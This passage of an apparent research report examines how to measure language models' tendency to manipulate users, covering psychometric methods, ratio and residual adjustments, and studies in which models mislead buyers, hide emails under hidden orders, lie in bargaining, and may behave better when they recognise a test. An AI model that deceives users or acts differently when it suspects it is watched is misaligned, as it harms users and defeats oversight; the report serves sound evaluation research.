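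The difficulty ratings need to be independent of the model's wording. If they were based on how often raters miss the errors as the model wrote them, an easy error with persuasive wording would count as a hard one, and the adjustment would remove the effect it should reveal. Experts with plenty of time could rate the mistake itself, but they may disagree. Matching also requires a lot of data. In a test of 250 questions, the new model would make about 30 errors, of which only 7 or 8 would be easy. Collecting 100 easy errors would take more than 3,000 outputs.

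Comparing one model before and after feedback training avoids some of these problems, because both versions start from the same knowledge. Zhou's results show the advantage, since the number of wrong answers barely changed while the rater accepted many more of them. The comparison should include a control trained on correct answers, to separate the effects of the reward from those of further training. However, feedback training may change what the model gets wrong. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, accuracy rose by 23 points, so the remaining errors could be quite different from the original errors. The comparison also doesn't transfer to the next generation of models, which may start from different knowledge. Outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model as it was before feedback training.

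To measure the effect of presentation, researchers can rewrite each output in a plain, neutral style, keeping any mistakes, and have separate groups of raters judge the original and rewritten versions. Suppose raters accept 47.5% of a new model's errors as originally written. If they accept 45% in neutral wording, presentation accounts for only 2.5 percentage points. If they accept 25%, it accounts for 22.5 points. Correct outputs need rewriting too, or raters could learn that a plain style signals a mistake.

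*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) adds persuasive language to incorrect mathematics solutions. All 14 model raters it tested were susceptible and often gave these solutions inflated scores. Because the mathematics stayed the same, the higher scores must have come from the wording.

But content and wording are often hard to separate. Wen and colleagues' trained model invented statistics to support a wrong answer. A rewriter who removes them changes the evidence as well as the style, but keeping them leaves the most misleading part in place. In a program, a clearer layout may expose the mistake. A rewriter may also correct an error by accident, so someone has to check every rewritten output against the answer key.

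If a task has a short, definite answer, the rater can instead work out its own answer before considering the model's. Zhou found that Qwen3 4B still had a false positive rate of 71.9% when told to recompute the solution and reject it if uncertain. The rate fell to 1.2% when the rater had to write down its own answer first, with the solution still in view. This requires a rater that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same rule made a 1.7B rater slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The rule may also fail to help a person who has three minutes and a long passage to read.

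## Can the tendency to manipulate be estimated as a quantity of its own?

Researchers can't yet reliably estimate the tendency to manipulate as a quantity of its own. The most developed method adapts statistical methods used for exams to measure tendencies, but its designers have tried it only on other traits. A simpler method compares a model's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour when told to manipulate, but it gives misleading results. Both methods assume that a model has a single tendency to manipulate, an assumption that recent experiments call into question.

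### Ability and difficulty on one scale

If two pupils each get 70% on different exams, we can't tell which of them knows more unless we also know how hard the exams were. Item response theory deals with this by placing test takers and questions, or "items", on the same scale. In its two-parameter logistic model, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

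Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker test takers from stronger ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%.

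Ability is hidden, so evaluators infer it by maximum likelihood, choosing the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Suppose a model gets two out of three items right, and a is 1 for all of them. If the difficulties are −1, 0 and 1, the best estimate of its ability is about 0.8. If they are 0, 1 and 2, the same raw score gives an estimate of about 1.8, because the test is harder.

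*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes extending this approach from abilities to dispositions such as suggestibility, which evaluators would measure with items that test whether a model drops a correct answer under social pressure. However, the standard curve only rises with θ. That suits ability, because knowing more never makes a correct answer less likely, but it doesn't suit deference, because a good adviser should give way to evidence and not to mere insistence.

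### A band instead of a threshold

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues solve this problem by giving each item an ideal band. A model does well on the item if its propensity lies inside the band, and badly if it has too little or too much of the trait. They multiply two logistic curves, one for each end:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

θ is now the model's propensity, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper ends of the band. The other two terms are corrections. With r as half the width of the band, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)². They make the probability exactly 100% in the middle of the band and keep it close to 50% at the ends, however narrow the band is.

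One of their items asks a researcher to choose between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, and a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth $387 on average, so the guaranteed $500 is the best choice. On a scale from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse), the band for this item is −1 to +3. With a base discrimination of 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Model's risk aversion (θ) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
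|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the $500 | 4% | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% |

The last figure looks wrong. An extremely risk-averse model should take the guaranteed $500 almost every time, yet the formula gives it only a 54% chance. The cause is how GPT-4.1 was told to assign the bands. It had to check each level in turn and stop at +3 if even a model at that level would choose correctly. An upper end of +3 can therefore mean that no amount of risk aversion would lead to the wrong choice, but the formula treats it as a real limit. This may pull the estimates for strongly biased models towards the middle.

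Evaluators again estimate θ by maximum likelihood. Suppose a model succeeds on items with bands of −3 to 1 and −2 to 2, and fails on one with a band of −1 to 3. For each candidate value of θ, we multiply the probabilities of the three outcomes:

| Candidate θ | Success on −3 to 1 | Success on −2 to 2 | Failure on −1 to 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| −1 | 100% | 90% | 46% | 41% |
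| −1.5 | 98% | 75% | 67% | 49% |
| −2 | 90% | 54% | 83% | 40% |

The best estimate is close to −1.5. With hundreds of items, a computer searches for the peak in the same way.

The ordinary capability model is the special case in which items have no upper limit. In that case, b_u goes to infinity, the second curve and the correction A both become 1, and a′ becomes a. The model then reduces to σ(a(θ − b_l)), the two-parameter model with b_l as the difficulty. Capabilities and propensities can therefore share one framework, in which a capability is a trait whose items have no upper limit.

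### Easy items and what they showed

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 350 multiple-choice items for each trait and deliberately made them easy. On an ordinary benchmark, a wrong answer usually means that the model couldn't solve the problem, which hides any effect of its propensities. If nearly every model can work out the best option, a wrong choice is more likely to come from a bias. Each item has one option that would attract a model biased in one direction, one for the opposite bias, and a third that neither bias would favour, which lowers the score of a model that guesses.

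The items may not have been easy enough for every model. Llama 3.2, the smallest model tested, had the most extreme default result for risk, at −2.79. It may really prefer gambles, or it may fail to calculate that a 75.2% chance of $515 is worth less than $500.

The test covered twelve models, each run without a system prompt and with seven system prompts ranging from an absolute preference in one direction (−3) through neutral to an absolute preference in the other (+3). If the method works, the measured level should rise and fall with the prompted level. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait. Introversion was the exception, with only four of the twelve models reaching 0.9.

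The scale can have uneven steps even when the correlation is high. When GPT-4o was prompted to prefer red or blue, the correlation between its prompted and measured preferences was 0.96, but the measured preference was almost the same at the prompted levels −1, 0 and +1 (0.13, 0.24 and 0.17), then jumped to 2.47 at +2. The test also partly measures how well a model follows instructions, because the prompts spell out a decision rule, such as when to reject a gamble with a higher expected value. The results show that the method detects biases introduced by prompts, but they are weaker evidence that it measures the biases models have by default.

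An estimate of a trait can be precise even if the trait explains nothing about the model's behaviour. GPT-4o's default estimate for risk aversion was −1.34, with a standard error of only 0.02. But the measure of fit was −0.03, which normally means that the curve described the answers no better than a constant success rate would.

A further experiment tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. The researchers trained a predictor on ratings of what each question demands, first using 18 capabilities alone and then adding propensities. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

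They did this for a different set of twelve models on six existing benchmarks, including the SAT and a law school entrance test. On benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, adding propensities raised its AUROC by an average of 0.019, a small but significant gain, with improvements for ten of the twelve models (p = 0.0068). When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which is not significant (p = 0.38). Because the gain on unseen benchmarks came from ratings of the questions, not from the models' measured levels of each trait, it doesn't directly show that a level measured on one test carries over to another.

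The four traits are a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). None of them is manipulation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say their framework could also cover sycophancy, but they didn't test it.

### What an item for manipulation would need

Sycophancy fits the idea of a band well, but manipulation would usually need only an upper limit, since an adviser can't manipulate too little. The formula would then reduce to

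P(refrains) = σ(a(b_u − θ))

where θ is the tendency to manipulate and b_u is higher if the situation offers less temptation. With a at 1, a model with a tendency of 1 would refrain 88% of the time in a situation with a limit of 3, and 27% of the time in a more tempting one with a limit of 0. An evaluator could then compare two generations of models even if they had faced different situations, provided the limits were right.

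The items would also have to be easy, so that a model never refrains from manipulating merely because it lacks the skill. For example, a test could offer a model three ready-made replies to a hesitant customer: an honest one, one that invents a deadline, and an irrelevant one. Choosing between them takes little skill. However, a model that picks the honest reply from a list might still invent a deadline when it writes its own replies, which is the behaviour that would harm customers. Free conversation is more realistic, but the score would then again depend partly on how well the model writes and reads people.

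### Default behaviour divided by instructed behaviour

A simpler method needs no hidden variables. The evaluator measures how often a model manipulates by default, then how often it does so when told to, and divides the first rate by the second. The instructed rate serves as an estimate of ability, so the ratio is supposed to show how much of that ability the model uses without being told to.

In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained a manipulative cue when the instructions called for such cues, and 8.8% did when the instructions didn't call for them. The ratio, 8.8/30.3 = 0.29, doesn't show that the model uses 29% of its capacity to manipulate, because neither number measures what that conclusion requires.

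The instructed rate depends on obedience as well as ability. The two lower rows of this table are invented:

| | Default rate | Instructed rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, as measured | 8.8% | 30.3% | 0.29 |
| Successor trained to refuse such instructions | 8.8% | 12% | 0.73 |
| Successor that follows instructions more reliably | 8.8% | 60% | 0.15 |

All three models manipulate equally often by default. If a company deployed them with manipulative instructions, the successor trained to refuse would manipulate less than the original, and the more obedient successor would manipulate more. Yet the ratio is two and a half times the original's for the safer successor and only half the original's for the more dangerous one. Models do refuse this often in practice, as GPT-5.2 did when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories.

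The 8.8% isn't a default rate either, because the model still had a covert persuasive goal, which probably encourages manipulation, and an instruction not to deceive, which probably discourages it. An ordinary user's conversation has neither. If we instead use the 1.9% from simulated conversations in which the model only had to help someone decide, the ratio drops from 0.29 to 0.06. Even this may be too high, because some flagged replies could be false alarms, and in both other conditions simulated conversations contained more cues than real ones.

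Both rates also count cues regardless of how well they work. A model that learned to use guilt or fear more skilfully could keep the same two rates, and therefore the same ratio, while doing more harm. Publishing the default and instructed rates separately would be better, because a rise in the default rate would then be visible whatever happened to the instructed rate. A developer could estimate ability more accurately from a version of the model without refusal training, but outsiders can rarely test such a version.

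### Is there one tendency to estimate?

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* contains the most direct evidence on whether the same models manipulate most in every situation. The researchers ran 13,590 scenarios in six settings with six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. (The appendix lists the access codes of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for two of these, so they may be older than their labels suggest.)

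In each setting, they varied three factors. The framing ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and the incentive ranged from none to strong. The third factor, difficulty, was how much the circumstances made the model's goal harder to reach, for example because the product it had to sell was defective.

| Setting | What the model does | What the score measures | Factor with the largest effect |
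|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | States how much it values tokens that it has to share | How often it overstates by more than 10% | Incentive |
| Debate | Argues for a false answer | How far three model jurors move towards that answer | Difficulty |
| Village Commons | Decides how much to pay into a common pool | Share of its tokens that it keeps | Framing |
| Sales | Answers a buyer's factual questions | Share of misleading or false answers | Difficulty |
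| Committee | Rates candidates, with a hidden tie to one of them | How much it favours that candidate in private ratings | Difficulty |
| Inbox Triage | Sorts a manager's email, with a hidden order to play down one topic | How much more often it hides messages on that topic than others | Framing |

The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five settings by how much they manipulated when the framing permitted it, then compared the rankings for all ten pairs of settings. The rank correlations averaged 0.055, and four of the ten were negative. The most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales. If a developer had tested only one of these settings, its ranking of the models would have depended heavily on which one it chose.

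Six models are enough to cast doubt on a strong general tendency but not to rule out a modest one. If two rankings of six models are unrelated, their correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.45 by chance. The individual correlations here ran from about −0.60 to 0.55, which is what we would expect from unrelated rankings. The average of the ten correlations is more informative because its standard deviation is only about 0.14. An average of 0.055 would be very surprising if one general tendency dominated and the true correlations were around 0.7, but not if they were around 0.2 or 0.3.

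Noise in the scores would also make any common tendency look weaker than it is. In Village Commons, each model's rate under the permissive framing comes from only 18 games. The observed correlation between two scores is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

The scores also measure different things. Debate measures efficacy, because the model is required to argue for the false answer and is scored on how far the jurors move. Sales measures how often the model chooses to mislead, whether or not the buyer believes it. The correlation of −0.54 between these two settings could mean that the models that mislead most often are not the most persuasive. The Committee score comes from private ratings made before any discussion, so it measures bias rather than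 influence. A fairer test of a common tendency would use the same kind of score in every setting.

The finding about difficulty matters more for comparing model generations. In the three settings where the model could misstate a known truth (Debate, Sales and Committee), difficulty affected the score more than framing or incentives did in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the other three settings, it did so in none. The researchers predicted the result for Inbox Triage before running it, which makes the pattern more believable. But there are only six settings, and when the researchers allowed for this, the difference between the two groups of settings was not statistically significant (p = 0.106).

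A seller with a defective product has more to hide than one with a good product. If evaluators test an old model mostly on good products and a new one mostly on defective ones, the new model may look more manipulative even if the tendency hasn't changed. Item response theory can correct for such differences between tests, but only if there is a single underlying tendency to measure. If the tendency differs by setting, each setting needs a separate estimate.

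Inbox Triage also shows that the ratio of default to instructed behaviour can be meaningless or undefined. GPT-5.5 scored 0.057 when the prompt only hinted that it should handle certain messages quietly, and −0.005 when the prompt openly permitted it to hide them. Dividing the first score by the second gives about −11, which has no sensible interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero in nearly every condition, so its ratio would be zero divided by zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.198 even when the prompt told it never to let the topic affect its decisions. The researchers attribute this to unreliable instruction-following, which means a weakness in capability can look like a strong tendency to manipulate.

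Even within one setting, a single rate can hide large differences in how badly a lie would mislead a user. In Bargaining, Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B lied at similar rates, about 12% and 10%, and mostly by small amounts. Only 6% of Claude's lies and 1% of Llama's overstated the true value by more than 200 points, compared with 76 to 100% of the lies told by the other four models.

An overall score can also hide changes caused by further training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on harmful medical advice and looked for side effects. In a preliminary run with seven measures of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, although two measures, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, had clearly shifted. None of the measures Kaplan describes in detail concerns manipulation of a user, but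 a combined manipulation score could hide changes in the same way. If a new model flatters more and invents fewer deadlines, the total may stay the same while people who are susceptible to flattery are worse off.

Kaplan also found that a tendency can depend on a model's settings. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers. When it did, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. An evaluator who tested an old model without reasoning and a new one with it could mistake the effect of this setting for an improvement in character.

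Stronger models are also better at recognising tests, and if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the estimate of its tendency to manipulate will be too low. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from real conversations. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the best in their families, with Anthropic's AUROC rising from 0.76 to 0.89. This shows whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they act on the suspicion. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) reports that telling 35 open models that a grader would assess their replies lowered their compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 percentage points on average. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points,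 so the models may simply have become more cautious. Most of the study's measures of test awareness were unrelated to one another, although models that recognised tests better tended to be less resistant to changes in framing. Statistical adjustment can't solve this problem if all the data come from tests, because θ then describes only how the model behaves in tests. Estimating how it treats ordinary users requires conversations that it can't distinguish from real ones, and these become harder to construct as models improve.

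## What happens when a score is adjusted for a capability index?

Adjusting a manipulation score for a capability index can make the same pair of results look like an improvement, a deterioration or no change, depending on the formula and sometimes on the index's zero point. The adjustment is appealing because it needs no new experiment. A capability index combines many benchmark results into one number per model, so anyone with manipulation scores for two models can look up their index values and remove the part of the scores that capability predicts.

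### Four adjustments

Write m for a model's manipulation score and c for its value on the index. The simplest adjustment divides one by the other:

ratio = m / c

A residual is the difference between a model's score and the score one would expect at its level of capability. The evaluator fits a straight line to the results of many other models, with intercept α and slope β, and subtracts its height:

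residual = m − (α + βc)

A model with a residual of +2 manipulates 2 percentage points more often than is usual for its capability.

A partial rank correlation describes a group of models instead of scoring a single one. It measures how far manipulation goes with another property y, such as the release date or the score on a second test, among models of similar capability:

partial correlation = (r_my − r_mc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_yc²))

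Suppose flattery and deception have a rank correlation of 0.6 across models, and each has a rank correlation of 0.7 with capability. The partial correlation between flattery and deception, adjusted for capability, is (0.6 − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.22, so capability accounts for most of their apparent link.

Matching needs no fitted line, because the evaluator compares only models with nearly equal index values:

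matched difference = average of (m_new − m_old) over pairs with nearly equal c

Successive flagship models are rarely equally capable, but a developer's new small model may match its old large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) rates the capability of OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 at 1.60 and that of the later, smaller GPT-4o-mini at 1.66. If GPT-4o-mini manipulated much more than GPT-4, greater general capability could hardly explain the difference. But developers often train small models differently from large ones, so the result might not hold for the developer's new flagship.

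### One pair of results, three verdicts

Suppose one model manipulates in 10% of test conversations and scores 50 on the capability index, and its successor manipulates in 14% and scores 70. Dividing the percentage by the index gives 0.20 for both models, so the successor looks no more manipulative for its ability.

Suppose the makers of the index subtract 40 from every model's value. The models haven't changed and the gap between them is still 20 points, but the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.47. If they add 50 instead, the ratio rises.

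To calculate the residual, suppose manipulation rises by 0.1 percentage points per index point across other models, and the old model lies on that trend line. The 20-point gain on the capability index then predicts a rise of 2 percentage points in manipulation. The actual rise was 4 percentage points, so the new model's residual is +2 percentage points.

| Adjustment | Old model | New model | Verdict on the new model |
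|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, original index | 10/50 = 0.20 | 14/70 = 0.20 | Unchanged |
| Ratio, 40 subtracted from the index | 10/10 = 1.00 | 14/30 = 0.47 | Better by more than half |
| Ratio, 50 added to the index | 10/100 = 0.10 | 14/120 = 0.117 | Worse by 17% |
| Residual, slope 0.1 | 0 | +2 points | Worse |

Shifting the index doesn't affect the residual, because the intercept α shifts to compensate. The residual does depend on the slope β. It changes by 4 − 20β, so a slope of 0.2 would leave it unchanged and a slope of 0.3 would improve it by 2 points.

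Dividing a score by the index and fitting a line are closely related methods. Two models have the same ratio when they lie on the same straight line through the origin, so dividing assumes that a model with an index of zero would never manipulate and that manipulation increases in proportion to the index. Fitting a line at least lets the data determine the line's value at an index of zero.

### Where a real index puts its zero

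The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, has no natural zero. It applies item response theory to benchmarks, so adding the same constant to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale arbitrary and absolute values meaningless by themselves, and warns that the two fixed points may change.

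The choice of zero point can determine whether the adjusted score rises or falls from one model to another. Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach behind the index, put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common sense. On that earlier scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet manipulated in 10% of test conversations and GPT-5 in 14%. The ratio of manipulation rate to capability would then be 21% higher for GPT-5 on the current index, but 4% lower on the earlier scale. Temperature ratios also depend on the zero point, so 20°C (68°F) isn't twice as warm as 10°C (50°F).

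The capabilities score that Ren and colleagues used in 2024 is even less suitable for division, because it is centred on zero and every below-average model would get a negative ratio.

Differences between index values are easier to defend. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so it is reasonable to fit a line. However, Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new results can change the values of old models. The values are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's list of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro is at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 is at 162.5, but both have intervals about 6 points wide. An evaluator who adjusts for the index should therefore publish the values used and the date.

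### The statistical case against ratios

Statisticians warned about such ratios long before language models existed. In *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, Kronmal (1993) discusses biologists' habit of adjusting one measurement by dividing it by another, and notes that researchers had largely ignored earlier warnings from Karl Pearson, Jerzy Neyman and others. Kronmal shows that ratios can lead to misleading conclusions in regression analyses and recommends avoiding them there.

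Dividing two unrelated scores by the same capability index can make them correlated. In an invented example, four models have an index of 20 and four have an index of 80. Each group contains one model for each combination of a 10% or 14% flattery rate and a 10% or 14% deception rate, so the two rates are uncorrelated with each other and with capability. Dividing both rates by the index raises their correlation to about 0.9. It also creates a link with capability, since the average ratio is 0.60 for the weak models and 0.15 for the strong ones.

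This doesn't make all ratios invalid. Prairie and Bird (1989) object in *Some misconceptions about the spurious correlation problem in the ecological literature* that ecologists were rejecting legitimate hypotheses merely because two variables shared a term. The conditional flip rate, for example, is a sensible ratio because each correct answer in its denominator is an opportunity for one flip. Dividing a manipulation score by a capability index lacks this justification because an index point isn't an opportunity to manipulate.

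### What image recognition researchers learned

Researchers who study image classifiers encountered the same problem earlier. A classifier is robust if it still works on unusual pictures, but a better classifier makes fewer mistakes on those pictures partly because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested classifiers on photographs spoiled by fog, blur, noise and other corruptions, 15 kinds in all, at five levels of severity. Their corruption error is a classifier's error rate on the spoiled pictures divided by that of AlexNet, an older classifier. They also defined a relative version, which first subtracts the error rate on clean pictures:

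relative corruption error = (E_spoiled − E_clean) / (AlexNet's E_spoiled − AlexNet's E_clean)

The newer ResNet-50 did clearly better than AlexNet on the plain measure, averaging 76.7 against 100 (lower is better), but the relative measure showed almost no progress and perhaps a slight decline.

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean pictures and 80% of spoiled ones, and a newer classifier misclassifies 20% and 64%. The newer classifier's plain corruption error is 64/80 = 0.80, a 20% improvement, but its relative corruption error is (64 − 20)/(80 − 40) = 1.10, which is 10% worse. Readers comparing adjusted scores need the formula as well as the name, because the same name can refer to different formulas. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of medical images, uses "relative corruption error" for the error on spoiled pictures divided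 by the error on clean ones. This gives 2.0 for AlexNet and 3.2 for the newer classifier, which is 60% worse.

Subtraction also favors models that perform badly to begin with. A classifier that got every picture wrong would have a perfect relative corruption error of zero, because corrupting the pictures couldn't make its performance any worse.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used a residual instead. They tested 204 classifiers both on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on new sets of pictures. To find the expected relation between the two accuracies, they fitted a line to 78 ordinary classifiers that had no special training for robustness. Their measure is

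effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy expected from the standard test

They motivate it with two imaginary classifiers. One drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new pictures, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new pictures, but they would call the first more robust because its accuracy fell less. On a close replication of ImageNet, the line fitted almost perfectly, and most techniques that seemed to improve robustness had only improved general accuracy.

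A residual can improve while the raw score gets worse. Classifiers hardened against maliciously altered pictures were on average 6.7 points above the line on one video test, but hardening lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers on that test by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how much a treatment changes a classifier's accuracy. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) likewise treats a high residual as insufficient without high accuracy.

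The equivalent for manipulation is easy to exploit. With a slope of 0.1, a developer could lower a model's residual by 2 points by training it to write better code until its index rose by 20, even though users would encounter as much manipulation as before.

### Different yardsticks, different lines

The result also depends on which capability the evaluator adjusts for. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC classifiers mostly looked more robust when expected performance was based on accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet classifiers looked more robust when it was based on accuracy on YFCC pictures. Each group did relatively badly on the data it hadn't trained on, which lowered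 the performance expected of it.

When Shi and colleagues adjusted for both accuracies at once, the average advantage of the YFCC classifiers shrank from 2.59 points to 0.77. The average advantage of classifiers trained on another collection, LAION, shrank from 5.96 points to zero. Earlier researchers had taken these advantages as evidence that a new training method made classifiers more robust.

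Language models differ in their strengths too. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If an index gives a lot of weight to coding, which presumably does little to help a model manipulate anyone, a model that is especially good at coding would have a high index value and therefore a high expected manipulation score. Its residual would then make it look less inclined to manipulate than it is. Shi and colleagues' remedy requires knowing what every model was trained on, which commercial developers rarely disclose. An evaluator could still repeat the adjustment with several indices and check whether the result changes.

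The relation may not be a straight line either. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to log-odds, partly because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, but the relation still wasn't linear on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 got almost none of these pictures right. Among stronger ones, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A difficult test of manipulation could behave similarly. A line fitted to models too weak to manipulate would predict almost no manipulation from the next model, so that model would seem alarmingly manipulative even if its score were normal for its capability.

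*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents many straight-line trends in image recognition but also gives examples of tests without one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes how mislabelled data and irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that classifiers with better standard accuracy do worse on new pictures. Evaluators should therefore plot the data before subtracting anything.

### When the adjustment removes the effect

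Even when the fit is perfect, adjusting for capability can hide a real increase in manipulation, because greater capability may be what causes the increase. Suppose a new model manipulates more people than its predecessor because it is better at working out what each of them fears. Its manipulation rate rises from 10% to 14%, and its capability index is 20 points higher. If manipulation rises by 0.2 percentage points per index point across models, the index predicts the whole increase and the residual doesn't change, even though 40% more people have been manipulated. The adjustment has removed the effect that a regulator or a user would want to know about.

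Whether to adjust a score for capability depends on the purpose. The increase that comes with capability should stay in the score if the aim is to measure how much harm the new model does. Someone who wants to know whether its training encouraged manipulation has a reason to remove the part due to skill, but a capability index does this crudely. A more capable model may also be more inclined to manipulate, for example because it has learned that manipulation works, and subtracting the expected score removes that change in propensity too.

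Safety training also tends to improve along with capability. Suppose capability alone adds 0.2 percentage points of manipulation per index point, while improvements in safety training remove 0.1. A line fitted to past models then has a slope of 0.1. If a developer uses the old safety training on a model 20 index points higher, manipulation rises from 10% to 14%. The line predicts 12%, so the residual is +2. This residual comes from the missing improvement in safety training, but it looks like a fault introduced by the new training.

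Adding the release date to the regression does not help much, because date and capability rise so closely together among leading models that a regression can barely separate their effects. In Epoch AI's list, the index rises from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Including smaller and older models would help, but these also differ in how their developers trained them. Taori and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fitting their line only to classifiers without robustness training. The equivalent here would be to fit the line only to chat models without safety training, but few developers release any.

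A residual also compares a model with other models. If every developer started rewarding replies that flatter users, manipulation would rise in all models, and the line would rise with it. A model with a residual of zero would then match its competitors while leaving its users worse off than before.

### Too few models

Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 ordinary classifiers. Studies of manipulation often have about a dozen models, several from one developer. Four sizes of the same model share most of their training data and methods, so they provide less information than four unrelated models. A new flagship is particularly difficult to adjust for because it is often more capable than any model used to fit the line, and its expected score is then an extrapolation. In the invented example, if the data are compatible with any slope between 0 and 0.3, the change in the residual could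 be anywhere from +4 to −2 points.

Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks shows how unstable partial correlations can be when there are few models. With about 20 models, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if its true size was at least about 0.62.

One estimate relates recognising harmless agent sessions as harmless to avoiding blackmail and leaks. The partial correlation was +0.41 with 18 models, +0.37 with 20 and +0.23 with 25. Also giving credit for recognising unsafe sessions lowered the 20-model figure from +0.37 to +0.04. Publishing only the first figure would have given a quite different impression of how the two behaviours are related.

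The strongest partial correlation, +0.72, was between refusing or failing to complete harmful tasks and resisting prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Its 95% interval was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Because Wang and colleagues adjusted only for scores on knowledge exams, the correlation could still reflect skill in planning or using tools.

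### Which decision needs which number

Suppose the scores of 10% and 14% count successful manipulation per 100 opportunities. They could arise from these attempts and success rates:

| | Old model | New model | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 opportunities | 10 | 14 | Whether to release the model |
| Attempts per 100 opportunities | 25 | 20 | Whether the training reduced the tendency |
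| Success rate of attempts | 40% | 70% | Whether the model is near a capability threshold |

The new model tries to manipulate people less often but succeeds more often when it does. A reader could infer from the residual of +2 that the training had made the model more manipulative, although its tendency to manipulate had fallen by a fifth. The ratio stayed at 0.20, so a reader who saw only the ratio would miss both changes.

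To decide on a release, the developer needs the unadjusted total, multiplied by the number of opportunities the model will have. A million opportunities would mean 140,000 successes instead of 100,000, and it makes no difference to the people affected that a capability index predicted some of them. To judge training, the developer needs the attempt rate in comparable situations, ideally from the same model before and after the training. This matched comparison requires neither an index nor a line, though the developer should check that the training didn't also change the model's capability.

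An appendix to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists capabilities and propensities separately. In examples given by the law firm BCLP, the ability to evade human oversight is a capability, while lawlessness and misalignment with human intent are propensities. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

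An index-adjusted score would be a poor basis for the Code's exemption from outside evaluation, because the developer has to compare the new model with the reference model on capability and propensity separately. The two models could have the same adjusted score even if the new one had higher capability and lower propensity.

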